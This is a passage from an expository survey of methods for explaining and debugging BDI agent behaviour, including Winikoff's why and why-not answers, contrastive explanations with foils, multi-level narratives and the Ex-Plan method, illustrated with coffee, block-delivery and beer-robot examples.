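whynot_N(S) = !t_N0 ∧ one of:
                (¬G)_N0    if that plan was not applicable
                why✗(P)    if the agent tried the plan and it failed before S
                why✓(Pj)   if another plan, Pj, succeeded first
```

Each case can arise in the coffee scenario. If someone asks why Jo went to the shop and didn't take a pod, the answer is that Ann was not in her office at step 1. If they ask why Jo didn't go to the kitchen, the answer is that Jo tried the kitchen plan but could not borrow a card. In another run, Jo got a card and had coffee in the kitchen. If someone asks why Jo didn't go to the shop in that run, the answer is that the kitchen plan worked, along with the reasons it worked.

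If several plans contain the missing step, the answer joins their explanations with "or". If the agent took the step later, the answer is ⊥ with a note that it came later.

The definition covers only plans that contain the step directly. Suppose someone looking at Jo's walk to the shop asks why Jo didn't use their own card. Taking one's own card belongs to a plan for a different goal, getting a staff card, so the definition gives no answer. The same question about the attempt to borrow a card at step 3 would get the answer that Jo has no card. The person asking therefore needs to know the program well enough to pick the right step.

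### Finding a bug in a block-delivery agent

Winikoff demonstrates the method on a single-agent version of Blocks World for Teams, the simulation in which robots fetch coloured blocks. Rooms 1 to 4 contain blocks b1 (red), b2 (blue), b3 (blue) and b4 (yellow), in that order. The agent must deliver a red block, then a yellow one, then a blue one. It has five plans, all for the goal `deliver`. In the plans' conditions, `~` means "not", and capital letters are variables that the agent fills in when it checks a plan.

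| Plan | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | `nextColour(done)`: there is nothing left to deliver | Record that the job is done |
| d2 | `colour(B,C) & nextColour(C) & ~holding(B)`: block B has the colour needed next, and the agent is not holding B | Go to B, pick it up, take up `deliver` again |
| d3 | `holding(B) & colour(B,C) & nextColour(C)`: the agent is holding a block of the colour needed next | Go to the drop zone, put the block down, take up `deliver` again |
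| d4 | `holding(B) & colour(B,C) & ~nextColour(C)`: the agent is holding a block of another colour | Put the block down, take up `deliver` again |
| d5 | `place(P) & ~beenthere(P)`: there is a place the agent has not visited | Go there, take up `deliver` again |

The run has 19 numbered steps. All are actions except step 15, which Winikoff includes because the questions refer to it.

| Steps | What the agent did | Result |
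|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Went to room 1 and block b1, picked it up, took it to the drop zone, put it down | Red delivered |
| 6–8 | Went to rooms 2, 3 and 4 | Learned where the other blocks are |
| 9–12 | Went to b4, picked it up, took it to the drop zone, put it down | Yellow delivered |
| 13–14 | Went to b3 and picked it up | Holding a blue block |
| 15 | Took up `deliver` again | Chose d2 |
| 16–17 | Went to b2 and tried to pick it up | Failed, because it was already holding b3 |
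| 18–19 | Went to the drop zone and put b3 down | Blue delivered |

After the failure at step 17, the agent fell back on d3, which had been applicable since step 15. All three blocks arrived in the right order, so a test of the final result would have passed. The only symptoms were a wasted trip to b2 and one failed action.

The programmer begins with the failed action and asks four questions.

1. *Why did you do `pickUp` at step 17?* The agent had taken up `deliver` at step 15. The condition of d2 was true, because b2 was blue, blue was needed next and the agent was not holding b2. The condition of d1, the only plan listed earlier, was false. The preceding step, going to b2, had succeeded because nobody had delivered b2 yet. These are the parts of the formula for `why_N(S)`, filled in from the trace. The programmer sees that d2 was the wrong plan, since the agent already had a blue block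 and should have delivered it.
2. *Why didn't you go to the drop zone instead?* The answer is ⊥, because the agent did go there, at step 18. The right plan therefore exists and works. The fault must be in the condition of d2 or in the order of the plans.
3. *Why did you believe the condition of d2 at step 15?* Because the agent put down the yellow block at step 12, when b2 was already blue and the agent was not holding b2. Putting down the yellow block made blue the next colour, which completed the condition. The other two parts are the C0 of the definition. The programmer has no quarrel with the delivery or with the colour of b2, and asks about the third part.
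4. *Why did you believe at step 12 that you were not holding b2?* Because this had been true since the start of the run.

The condition was meant to stop the agent from picking up a second block, but it had not changed after the agent picked up three. This seems odd, so the programmer looks at the condition again and finds the bug. `~holding(B)` checks only whether the agent is holding the particular block it is about to fetch. The plan should be unusable when the agent is holding any block, which requires a separate variable, `~holding(B′)`. The error did not affect the red and yellow deliveries because there was only one block of each colour.

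The answers lead a developer to the faulty condition but do not determine how to fix it. Listing d3 before d2 would also have prevented the failure in this run. However, that change would not help an agent that was holding a blue block when a teammate's delivery changed the next colour to yellow, since d2 could still send it to fetch a yellow block while it held the blue one. Ko and Myers make the same point about the Whyline, which traces causes and leaves the choice of a fix to the developer.

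### Limits of the method

Winikoff's paper includes no user study, and he left the user interface and the evaluation to future work. He expected agent programmers to benefit as much as the Whyline's users had, because it is hard to follow causes backwards through an agent's run, but the evidence for faster debugging comes from the Whyline's use with Alice and Java. He also did not test the answers by changing a cited belief and running the agent again.

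Like the trace terms, the definitions also assume that the agent finishes with one goal before it turns to another. Koeman and colleagues adapted the "why" answers to agents that switch between intentions, but left "why not" for later work. Winikoff's language also has no plans triggered by new beliefs, so his method could not explain why the domestic robot responded to its owner's request. He lists both limitations as future work, along with handling plans that are applicable in several ways at once, as d2 was when the agent knew of two blue blocks.

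"Why not" answers can also refer only to plans that somebody wrote. The designers' missing reasons matter here too. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents* quotes a 2009 paper by Haynes and colleagues, who argued that such questions also require the reasons for rejecting other behaviours. In the second question of the block example, the programmer asked why the agent went for b2 *before* going to the drop zone, but learned only that it went to the drop zone afterwards. Winikoff later developed separate definitions for questions that name an alternative.

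In Ko and Myers's early studies of Alice programmers, 68% of the questions were "why not" questions, and one participant called the first prototype useless because it did not accept them. The Java programmers rarely used them, possibly because some answers took up to a minute to compute.

The method also relies on the programmer to direct the search. Even in a program with five plans, finding the bug took four well-chosen questions, and after each answer the programmer had to decide which part looked suspicious. Some users of the Java Whyline overlooked the chain of events that mattered and returned to it only after investigating all the others.

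In *An algorithmic debugging approach for belief-desire-intention agents*, Ahlbrecht (2023) follows up a suggestion of Winikoff's and has the debugger question the programmer, instead of the other way round. The debugger goes through the tree of goals from one run and asks whether the agent achieved each goal and was right to adopt it. If the agent achieved a goal properly, the debugger skips everything below it. If not, the debugger moves down to the sub-goals, and stops at a failed goal that has no failed sub-goals.

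In Ahlbrecht's example, an agent has to find a red block, have it packaged and deliver it, but the delivery fails. The programmer answers that the agent did not complete the task, that it did prepare itself and get a red block, and that it did not process the block properly, because it was no longer holding the block after packaging. Processing has no sub-goals, so the bug must be in the plan for processing, which lacks a final step to pick the block up again. Finding the bug took four answers, not counting those about whether each goal was right to adopt, and the debugger skipped seven lower goals.

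The programmer still has to judge whether the agent's state was correct at each point, but no longer has to think of the questions. The technique works best for goals that the agent wrongly adopted or failed to achieve. It works less well for a goal that the agent should have adopted but didn't, because that goal is not in the tree.

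## Turning a trace into reasons a user can understand

The answers so far suit programmers. Winikoff's answer to "why did you go to the shop?" includes `(¬pre(borrow_card))_3`, which means that the pre-condition for borrowing a card was false at step 3. Someone who knows the program can use this to investigate further. A visitor who sees Jo leave the building for coffee learns little from this correct answer, because it refers to parts of a program the visitor has never seen.

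### How people explain what they do

The psychologist Bertram Malle studied how people explain behaviour in everyday life. When something happens unintentionally, people cite plain causes: Jo spilled the coffee because the floor was wet. When someone acts on purpose, people mostly cite reasons, which are the considerations the person acted on. Malle distinguishes three types:

- beliefs, such as "Ann was out";
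- desires, such as "I wanted coffee";
- valuings, such as "I like good coffee", which in Malle's words, quoted by Winikoff and colleagues, "directly indicate the positive or negative affect toward the action or its outcome".

People also sometimes explain a deliberate action by describing the background to the person's reasons (Jo grew up in a city full of cafés) or what made the action possible (the shop was open late). Jo need not have considered either.

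BDI agents already have beliefs and goals, and Winikoff and colleagues added valuings. They cite evidence that people explain robots' behaviour, like that of humans, in terms of beliefs and desires. The agents' explanations use Malle's three types of reason, and also include what an action prepares for and what the agent has already tried without success. They do not cover background, such as the programmer's motive for writing `order(beer,5)`.

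### Harbers's patterns

Harbers developed explanations for virtual characters in training scenarios. Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) argue in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* that trainees learn more when they understand why the characters act as they do. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) write in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* that seeing a character's actual beliefs and goals can also alert trainees to their false assumptions about it.

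The character keeps a log of its actions and mental states. When a trainee asks about an action, an algorithm picks a belief or goal from a fixed position in the goal hierarchy. Depending on the pattern used, the algorithm gives the goal directly above the action, the belief that made the action possible, or the later step that the action prepares for. In an example from Sado and colleagues, a boy opens a window because he wants to see who is outside (goal), or because he believes someone is there (belief).

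The best pattern may depend on the action's place in the hierarchy. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues distinguish actions by whether the parent goal requires all of its children, requires them in sequence, or requires only one. They point out that explanations taken directly from the agent's reasoning need no additional information but may not be very good.

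These patterns ignore the options that the agent passed over. Winikoff and colleagues give an example of how Jo's choice would be explained in Harbers's style: "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room." If Jo also had money, this explanation does not show why Jo passed up the better coffee at the shop.

### A general method

In 2021, Winikoff and colleagues published a function that covers the other options too. Its inputs are a question of the form "why did you do A?", the goal-plan tree and the trace. Its output is a set of *explanatory factors*, each of which is one item to cite in the answer. If A is not in the trace, the answer is ⊥, as in the debugging method. Otherwise the function works down the tree and collects:

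1. *Pre-conditions.* The agent could not have performed an action unless its pre-condition held. The function skips any branch in which nothing happened before A, because that branch cannot have influenced A.
2. *The chosen option's condition.* At each choice node, the condition of the option that the agent took must have been true.
3. *The failed conditions of other options.* These explain why the agent could not take them.
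4. *Preferences.* If the agent could have taken another option, the function adds that it preferred the one it took.
5. *Parent goals.* The function adds the goals above A, except those at choice nodes. "Get coffee" is a choice node, and "get shop coffee" is more specific.
6. *Preparatory links.* If A brings about something that a later action B needs, and B can only happen after A, the function adds that the agent did A in order to do B.
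7. *Earlier failures.* If the agent tried an option and failed, the function says so and leaves that option out of the other factors.

Suppose that a staff card is available, Jo has money and Ann is out. Jo goes to the shop. If C stands for an option's condition and V for its quality, cost and distance, with the kitchen, office and shop numbered 1 to 3, the choice node contributes:

```
C3,  ¬C2,  {V1} ≺ V3
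```

Jo had money, Ann was not in her office, and Jo preferred what the shop offered to what the kitchen offered. If Ann had been in and Jo had still gone to the shop, the explanation would not include `¬C2`, and the preference would cover both alternatives.

In the other run, Ann leaves for a meeting before Jo reaches her office, and Jo goes to the shop instead. The table compares the answers to "why did you go to the shop?" in the two runs.

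| Factor | Ann was out from the start | Ann left before Jo arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-condition | None, as going to the shop has no pre-condition | None |
| Chosen option's condition | Jo had money | Jo had money |
| Failed condition | Ann was not in her office | None |
| Preference | Jo preferred the shop to the kitchen | Jo preferred the shop to the kitchen |
| Parent goal | Jo wanted to get shop coffee | Jo wanted to get shop coffee |
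| Preparatory link | Jo had to go to the shop in order to get coffee there | Jo had to go to the shop in order to get coffee there |
| Earlier failure | None | Jo tried to get coffee from the office and failed |

Both answers are much closer to what a person would say than the debugging formula is. But the second answer never mentions Ann, so the visitor learns that the attempt at office coffee failed but not why. Winikoff's debugging method would go on to find the cause. The parent goal also adds little, since wanting shop coffee is almost implied by the question.

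### Where preferences come from

The function needs the agent's preferences as input. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a way for an agent to work these out from its *values*, which are general concerns such as health or wealth. In the paper's example, a care robot chooses a meal for an elderly person. The first four number columns below show how each meal would change four values.

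| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total shortfall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 9,126 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 7,674 |
| Pizza from a local firm | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 10,331 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 10,550 |

Each value v has a target T(v) and a current level S(v), which falls over time if the robot does nothing to promote it. The importance of the value for a goal g is:

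```
sal(v,g) × f(T(v) − S(v)),   where f(x) = (max{x, 0})²
```

Here `sal` is a weight that measures how much the value matters for that goal. A value that has reached its target has no importance. Because the formula squares the shortfall, a value 50 points below target counts 25 times as much as one 10 points below.

The robot passes its options to a solver, which looks for the plans with the smallest total across all values. The last column of the table gives this total when every value starts 50 points below target and every weight is 1. The frozen meal has the lowest total, and Cranefield and colleagues also report it as the best choice when all four values are equally important. If wealth overrides the other values, the best choice is toast.

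Values are useful in explanations because a few of them can account for many different decisions. A concern for health affects both what someone eats and whether they walk or drive to the shop. Cranefield and colleagues expect this to help users predict what the agent will do, but they left the mechanism for producing explanations based on values to future work.

The system carries out the solver's choice by adding a test to the context condition of each plan involved, so that only the recommended plan is applicable. An explanation based only on these conditions in the trace would wrongly imply that the robot had no alternative to the frozen meal. The explainer also needs a record of the values and the solver's result. Without it, nobody can check whether a preference cited in the explanation determined the choice.

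### Choosing factors and putting them into English

Even the small coffee tree produces five factors for one action, and larger trees produce more. The function removes some material, such as goals at choice nodes, and a separate filtering step can remove more. It is uncertain how much to cut. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short. Davies and Esfandiari look for the smallest sufficient set because full explanations can lower people's confidence.

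A second algorithm turns the remaining factors into English. Most are simple, since the condition for the shop plan becomes "I had money". Preferences are harder, because an explanation has to say what was better about the chosen option. The wording depends on how important the attributes are:

- If quality matters most and the shop has the best coffee, the answer says so, and adds that quality is the most important attribute.
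- If quality and price matter equally and Jo starts near the shop, the answer says that the shop is better on quality and distance.
- If Jo chooses the kitchen although quality matters most, the answer admits that the coffee is worse and says that the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

The wording can affect how complete the answer is. In the second case, everything the answer says is true, but it leaves out the main point against the shop. The shop is the most expensive option, and price matters as much as quality. The third wording is more balanced because it includes this disadvantage. The sentences still contain program names, such as `getShopCoffee`.

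### Hiding events and translating program terms

Koeman and colleagues designed the "Why did you do that?" button for users of robots. By default, its explanations stop at the reason the agent selected a plan or created an intention, but the user can click on part of an answer to see more of the trace. For example, after asking why a robot lifted some rubble, the user can click to find out why it believed it was at position (5, 5).

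Koeman and colleagues also changed what an answer includes. Winikoff's debugging answers include the fact that the earlier steps of the plan succeeded, which Koeman and colleagues left out because they thought users would not see it as part of an explanation. They did state that the agent selected a plan containing the action, which Winikoff leaves implicit.

They take the vocabulary from a *predicate dictionary*, which pairs each term in the program with an English phrase. For instance, `state(X)` is paired with "the robot is in state X". A separate translation covers programming symbols, so `+!` becomes "added the goal".

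They tried this on a program for an unmanned aircraft that inspects oil rigs and wind farms. The aircraft chooses a route between the legs of a rig based on the wind and how much risk it is allowed to take. The program's developers said the explanations would be useful to the intended users, who are experts in flying such aircraft and inspecting rigs. This is weak evidence because the users themselves did not judge the explanations.

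The dictionary takes little effort to build and keeps each phrase close to the trace, but it changes only the wording, so the user still reads about selected plans. Someone also has to write the entries for each application, and a badly worded entry would make a correct trace misleading.

### The same run at three levels

In *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2023) proposed giving different readers different accounts of the same run. They call each account a *narrative*, a sequence of events written as sentences. In the 2023 version, the middle-level narrative was in the first person, as in "I believe b because Alice told me". *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) uses impersonal sentences instead and defines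 the levels more precisely.

They use a fuller version of the domestic robot example. The robot may not serve its owner more than ten beers a day, and it refuses when the owner asks for another beer.

| Level and reader | What the narrative includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation, for developers | Reasoning cycles, messages, the code of the available plans, and internal steps such as joining pieces of text | Any indication of which entries matter to the owner |
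| Design, for software designers | The robot had no applicable plan for the goal, created an intention to handle the failure, and sent the owner a message | The plans' code and the internal steps |
| Domain, for users | The owner asked for a beer, the daily limit ruled it out, and the robot refused | Goals, plans and intentions |

Each level has its own set of events and a function ρ, which maps an event to the events at the same level that explain it. Each level above the lowest also has a function b, which maps an event to the lower-level events it was built from. For example, "plan selected" and "intention created" in the Jason log are combined into "new intention" at the design level.

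Explanations at different levels should agree. If event x explains event y at the design level, then the lower-level events that make up x should also explain those that make up y. The simple version of ρ that Yan and colleagues give for Jason does not meet this requirement. At the design level, a new intention explains an action, but at the implementation level, only the creation of a goal explains the same action, not the selection of a plan or the creation of an intention. Yan and colleagues describe this version as an example that others could improve.

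Design-level explanations are easier to read but can omit the cause someone needs. In one test, the developer forgot to make the robot update its beliefs after a delivery of beer, so the robot ordered more. The implementation narrative shows that the robot chose a plan that applies only when no beer is available, which points to the missing belief. At the design level, ρ traces actions to intentions and intentions to goals, but never to beliefs. It would trace the second order to the goal of getting the owner a beer, and a designer might see nothing wrong.

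Yan and colleagues have built the two lower levels but not the domain level, which requires someone to list the events that matter to users, say which ones cause which, and match them to patterns at the design level. The owner could then read that the robot refused because of the daily limit, without knowing what an intention is. But the owner could not tell if the designer had matched the events wrongly. The prototype does not answer "why not" questions, and Yan and colleagues have not yet tested it with users.

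### Starting from the user's question

Users may ask about things that correspond to no goal or plan in the program. Mauri and Minor, in *Towards Explainable BDI Agents for End-users*, therefore start with the questions users want to ask. Their agents control simulated electric trikes that carry passengers on request. In a small survey, potential passengers wanted to ask questions like "Why is my trike late?" No trike has a goal of being late, so an explainer has no single decision to look up.

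In their design, the passenger picks a question from a list. Each question has a set of possible answers, and the system checks them all against the log. The checks differ by type of question.

| Question | Possible answers | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Why is my trike late? | An earlier passenger's trip, or a trip to the charging station, will not finish in time | Compare the times of the two trips |
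| Why is this trike responsible for me? | The control centre assigned the trip and the trike was well suited to it; the trike was less suited but kept the trip after negotiating with other trikes; another trike passed the trip on | Look for the matching record with the passenger's trip number |
| When will you arrive? | The time the trike currently expects | Read the latest belief |

To check whether an earlier passenger caused a delay, the system finds the record of the trike accepting the current passenger's trip. It searches backwards from there for the previous passenger trip the trike accepted, then looks up the most recent estimate of when that earlier trip will end. If the estimate is 10:10 and the current trip was due to start at 10:00, the system confirms that the earlier passenger caused the delay.

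A language model then puts the confirmed answer into everyday words, in as much detail as the passenger wants. Mauri and Minor had worked through the data structures and the check for lateness, but they were still building the full system and had not decided what it should say when several answers pass the checks.

Passengers get an answer to the question they asked, in terms they understand, but the system can only give answers that somebody thought of in advance. These don't yet cover traffic jams, so the design would work badly on a real street, where a jam, rather than an earlier trip, could make a trike late. Passengers also learn only that the two trips clashed, not why the trike accepted a trip for which it might be late, although that decision is in the log.

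## Answering relative to what the asker expected

A passenger who asks why a trike is late expected it to be on time. Many "why" questions rest on an expectation like this, and someone who misjudges it may answer the wrong question. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who explained that he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person who asked wanted to know why he robbed banks at all.

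A *contrastive question* has the form "why X rather than Y?", where X happened and Y did not. Y is called the *foil*, and people often leave it unsaid. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton points out that many "why" questions are contrastive, and that a cause may explain an event relative to one foil but not another. In his example of a famine in India, a drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries.

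Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes "why" questions in general as contrastive. Its example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If the program labels a picture "spider", the animal's eight legs explain why it chose "spider" rather than "beetle", but not why it chose "spider" rather than "octopus". It ruled out "octopus" because it only classifies arthropods.

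A *counterfactual question* asks what would have happened in different circumstances, such as "what would you have done if there had been beer in the fridge?" A contrastive question asks about something the agent did, and mentions an alternative only to show which reasons the asker wants. An explainer can often answer a contrastive question from the program and the trace, but answering a counterfactual question generally requires working out a run that never took place. Winikoff draws this distinction in his 2026 paper on contrastive explanations and leaves hypothetical questions for future work.

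### Causes that make the difference

The philosopher David Lewis proposed that to explain why E happened rather than F, we should cite a cause of E that would not have been a cause of F. His example was why he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains this, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. His wish to be among good friends does not explain it, because he had good friends in both places.

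Lipton objected that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, the invitation from Monash would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain his choice. He proposed that an explanation should instead cite a cause of the actual event that had no counterpart on the side of the foil. On this view, the Monash invitation explains the choice only if Oxford did not send one. Lipton admitted that this was too simple as it stood, partly because the two sides usually differ in several ways.

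In a BDI agent, a plan's context condition allows the agent to choose the plan but doesn't require it to. Having money allowed Jo to go to the shop, but it explains why Jo went there rather than to Ann's office only if the office was not an option. If Ann was in, the office was an option, and the explanation must be something else, such as a preference.

Lipton also asked why people name a foil. One difficulty with asking why something happened, rather than not happening, is that we have to imagine how the past would have differed if it had not happened, which is usually very unclear. If the domestic robot had not ordered beer, perhaps the owner would not have asked for one, or the robot would not have reached the fridge, or the fridge would have been full. Asking why the robot ordered beer rather than taking one from the fridge rules out the first two possibilities, because the robot would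 have needed the request and the trip to the fridge in either case.

### Winikoff's filter

Winikoff treats the foil as a filter. His method starts with the factors that explain why the agent did X, and drops those that do not help to explain why it did X rather than the foil F. It uses the goal-plan tree and the trace, and has a rule for each type of factor:

- *Goals.* Drop any goal that is above both X and F in the tree.
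- *Pre-conditions.* Keep the pre-conditions of X, but drop those of earlier actions. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, Winikoff argues that someone who asks about X is indicating that nothing before X was unexpected.
- *Conditions of the options the agent took.* Drop any condition that belongs to a node above both X and F.
- *Failed conditions and preferences.* Drop those from choices above both X and F, except for the lowest of these choices. That is where the agent took the branch leading to X and not the one leading to F.

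Suppose Jo takes their own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was also available and Jo had money, but Ann was out. The full answer to "why did you take your own card?" has six factors. The table shows how two foils affect them. Winikoff works through the first foil, and applying the same rules gives the results for the second.

| Factor | Rather than borrow a colleague's card | Rather than go to the shop |
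|---|---|---|
| Jo wanted kitchen coffee | Dropped | Kept |
| Jo had a card | Kept | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Dropped | Kept |
| Ann was not in her office | Dropped | Kept |
| Jo preferred using their own card to using a colleague's | Kept | Kept |
| Jo preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Dropped | Kept |

If the asker expected Jo to use the colleague's card, the explanation needs only two factors, that Jo had a card and that Jo preferred to use it. The other four factors explain why Jo chose the kitchen, which Jo would have done with either card.

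When the shop is the foil, the filter keeps all six factors, because the two branches separate at the top of the tree. Two of those factors, Ann's absence and the preference between the two cards, don't explain why Jo chose the kitchen over the shop. The filter removes reasons that apply equally to X and F, but it can leave in reasons for rejecting a third option.

### When the asker does not name a foil

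If the question has no explicit foil, Winikoff's method considers every *valid foil* and keeps any factor that it would keep for at least one of them. Roughly, a valid foil is an action F that the agent did not take but could have taken in place of X. Checking this exactly would mean searching through possible runs, so Winikoff uses a simpler test, which requires X and F to be under the same choice node and each to be a possible first action in its own branch.

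When Jo takes their own card, the valid foils are borrowing a card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The shop foil alone keeps all six factors in the answer to the open question, so it is as long as the full explanation.

Some actions have no valid foil. Going to the kitchen has none because it comes after getting a card, so it is never the first action in its branch and Jo had no choice left to make by then. A visitor puzzled by the walk to the kitchen would have to ask about getting the card instead.

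Everyday foils are also more varied than this definition allows. Winikoff's foils are always actions that would have replaced X, but Lipton points out that the two sides of a contrast are often compatible. For example, there can be a famine in India and another elsewhere. The owner might ask why the robot, rather than a guest, fetched the beer, or why it went now rather than later, and neither alternative is a branch in the robot's tree.

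People who hear a "why" question do not usually answer it for every possible foil. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how they work out which one the asker means. They showed 200 people 15 short scenes, which were variations on five situations. One group read that Sally had opened a window, for example, and that someone had asked why, and then picked the foil they thought the asker had in mind. Three other groups read the same scenes and answered different questions:

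| Question to the group | Correlation with the choice of foil |
|---|---|
| What could happen next? (asked before the event) | 0.58 |
| Which alternative is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

People's expectations after the event predicted the foil best. In one version of the window scene, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before the event, a reader might expect Frank to do something. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader is more likely to wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Participants chose from only three options each time, so the experiment does not show which foils they would have thought of themselves.

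Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same scenes to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B picked the foil most popular with people in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two much smaller models in 6 and 5. The models' answers about what could have happened instead did not reliably predict the foils they picked. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a "why" question.

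Winikoff recommends the same for BDI agents, because a contrastive answer may not address the question if it assumes the wrong foil. In one scenario he later showed people, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains that it has a spatula. This is a good answer for someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake. Someone who wondered why it didn't wait longer would need to know that the first side was ready, but the filter had removed that reason from the explanation.

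### The test on 1,000 random trees

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, at most five levels, and two to five children for every non-action node. He based these numbers on the 22-node pancake program used by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues. For each action in a tree, his software generated a run that included it, then compared the full explanation with the contrastive explanation for every valid foil.

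As full explanations grew beyond ten factors, the median length of contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a competition for agent programs, an elevator controller and a logistics application.

The definitions explain this result. A full explanation includes the pre-conditions of earlier actions and factors from every level of the tree above X, so it grows with the depth of the tree and the length of the run. The length of a contrastive explanation depends mainly on what lies between X and the choice that separates it from F, including the number of options at that choice.

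The test measures only length. The conditions in the random trees are arbitrary labels, so nobody could judge whether the filter kept the right ones. The test also leaves out actions with no valid foil. A median can hide cases like Jo's, where the filter removed four factors for one foil and none for another.

### Finding the event that ruled out the foil

Winikoff's answer for the domestic robot would refer to a missing belief, but the owner may also want to know when and how it went missing. Davies and Esfandiari designed their method, Ex-Plan, to find this event. It works directly on AgentSpeak plans and the trace, without a goal-plan tree. The asker must supply both the event to be explained and the foil.

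Suppose the owner asks why the robot ordered beer rather than getting one from the fridge. The event is `order(beer,5)` in cycle 8 and the foil is `get(beer)`. Ex-Plan produces the answer in four steps.

1. *Find the real plan.* If the trace links the order to a plan, Ex-Plan uses that link. Otherwise it searches backwards from the order for the latest plan selection that belongs to the same intention. The result is p5.
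2. *Find the foil plan.* Ex-Plan looks through the program for plans whose body contains `get(beer)`, and finds only p3. If it had found several, it would have taken the one whose trigger and context condition were most similar to those of p5.
3. *Find the differing conditions.* Ex-Plan lists what p3 requires and removes everything that p5 also requires.
4. *Find the event that ruled out the foil.* For each condition still on the list, Ex-Plan searches backwards from the selection of p5 for the latest event that made the condition false. In cycle 8, the robot removed its belief that beer was available in the fridge.

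The final answer is a short trail of events in which the robot stopped believing that there was beer in the fridge, selected p5 and placed the order. If the trace contains enough information about a change of belief, Ex-Plan can extend the trail back to the plan that caused the change.

For the third step, Davies and Esfandiari define `Pre(p)` as the trigger of a plan p together with each part of its context condition. In the last line below, the backslash means "without".

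```
Pre(p3) = { +!has(owner,beer), not has(beer),
            available(beer,fridge), at(fridge) }

Pre(p5) = { +!has(owner,beer), at(fridge),
            not available(beer,fridge) }

Pre(p3) \ Pre(p5) = { not has(beer), available(beer,fridge) }
```

Davies and Esfandiari report one differing condition, `available(beer,fridge)`, but their formula gives two, because p3 also requires that the robot has no beer and p5 does not. The second condition was true throughout the run and blocked nothing. The fourth step removes it because no event in the trace made it false, so the final answer is still correct.

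The formula is best understood as listing the conditions that could have blocked the foil plan. Whatever did block it must be on the list, because any condition that the two plans share was true when the agent selected the real one. But the list may also include conditions that were true and had no effect.

Relying on the fourth step to remove these conditions can also leave the actual reason out of the answer. If the fridge had been empty all along and the robot had never believed there was beer in it, no event would have made `available(beer,fridge)` false, so the search would find nothing. Ex-Plan could avoid this by first rebuilding the robot's beliefs at the moment it selected p5 and checking which conditions were false.

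The second step also involves a guess. When several plans contain the foil, Davies and Esfandiari assume that the asker means the plan closest to what happened. In Besch and Gerstenberg's experiment, closeness predicted which foil people had in mind, but people's views about what could have happened instead predicted it better.

Under Winikoff's definitions, the robot's explanation would include its belief that it was at the fridge as well as the same missing belief, although Davies and Esfandiari write that his method would leave only the missing belief. Winikoff's filter removes conditions by their position in the tree, and the whole context condition of p5 belongs to p5's own branch. Ex-Plan compares the contents of the two conditions, so it detects that both plans require the robot to be at the fridge.

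Another example shows how much the answer depends on how the programmer wrote the plans. A cleaning robot skips the dining room and cleans the kitchen. Its plan for the dining room requires that the room is next and not crowded. Both conditions were false, because news of heavy foot traffic had led the robot to change its belief about which room was next. The basic form of Ex-Plan returns a separate trail for each condition, and the reader has to work out that one event led to the other. Lipton left open the question of what to cite when there are several differences, and this is a small case of that problem.

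In the other example, a self-driving car turns left rather than right. The only differing condition is the belief that the route goes right, and the event is the removal of that belief. From this, the asker learns little more than that the car had decided not to turn right. The useful information is that the car had received a report of heavy traffic. This comes earlier in the trace, so Ex-Plan has to follow the change of belief further back to include it.

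These examples show that the method can find the relevant events in small programs with scripted percepts. Davies and Esfandiari did not test it on a large program or ask users to judge the answers.

### When the foil was also possible

In all of these examples, something made the foil plan unusable. The question is harder to answer if the agent could have used either plan. If p5 did not require the fridge to be empty, p3 and p5 would both be applicable when there was beer in the fridge, and the robot might order more beer anyway. Ex-Plan would still list two conditions in the third step, but both would be true, and the fourth step would find no event that had ruled out the foil.

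This case is the BDI version of Lewis's example of the two invitations. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that Ex-Plan could answer only if the trace also recorded why the selection function picked one plan over the other.

At an ordinary choice node, the explanation from Winikoff's method is that the agent preferred the option it took. In the basic version, though, the only evidence for that preference is the choice itself. If Jo went to the kitchen when the shop was available, the explanation would be that Jo preferred kitchen coffee, although Jo's priorities in the original scenario suggest the opposite. Winikoff notes that a programmer can add each option's effects to the tree, as in the 2021 version. Without those effects, "I preferred it" adds nothing to the fact that Jo chose it, and an agent that had picked at random would give the same explanation.

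### Explanation as a search for disagreement

A foil only hints at what the asker believes. One owner who expected the robot to fetch a beer may think there is still one in the fridge, while another may not know that the robot can place orders. Both would ask the same question, and Ex-Plan would give them the same answer. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) has the asker reveal more of these beliefs. Two parties explain an agent's behaviour by finding where their models of the run diverge.

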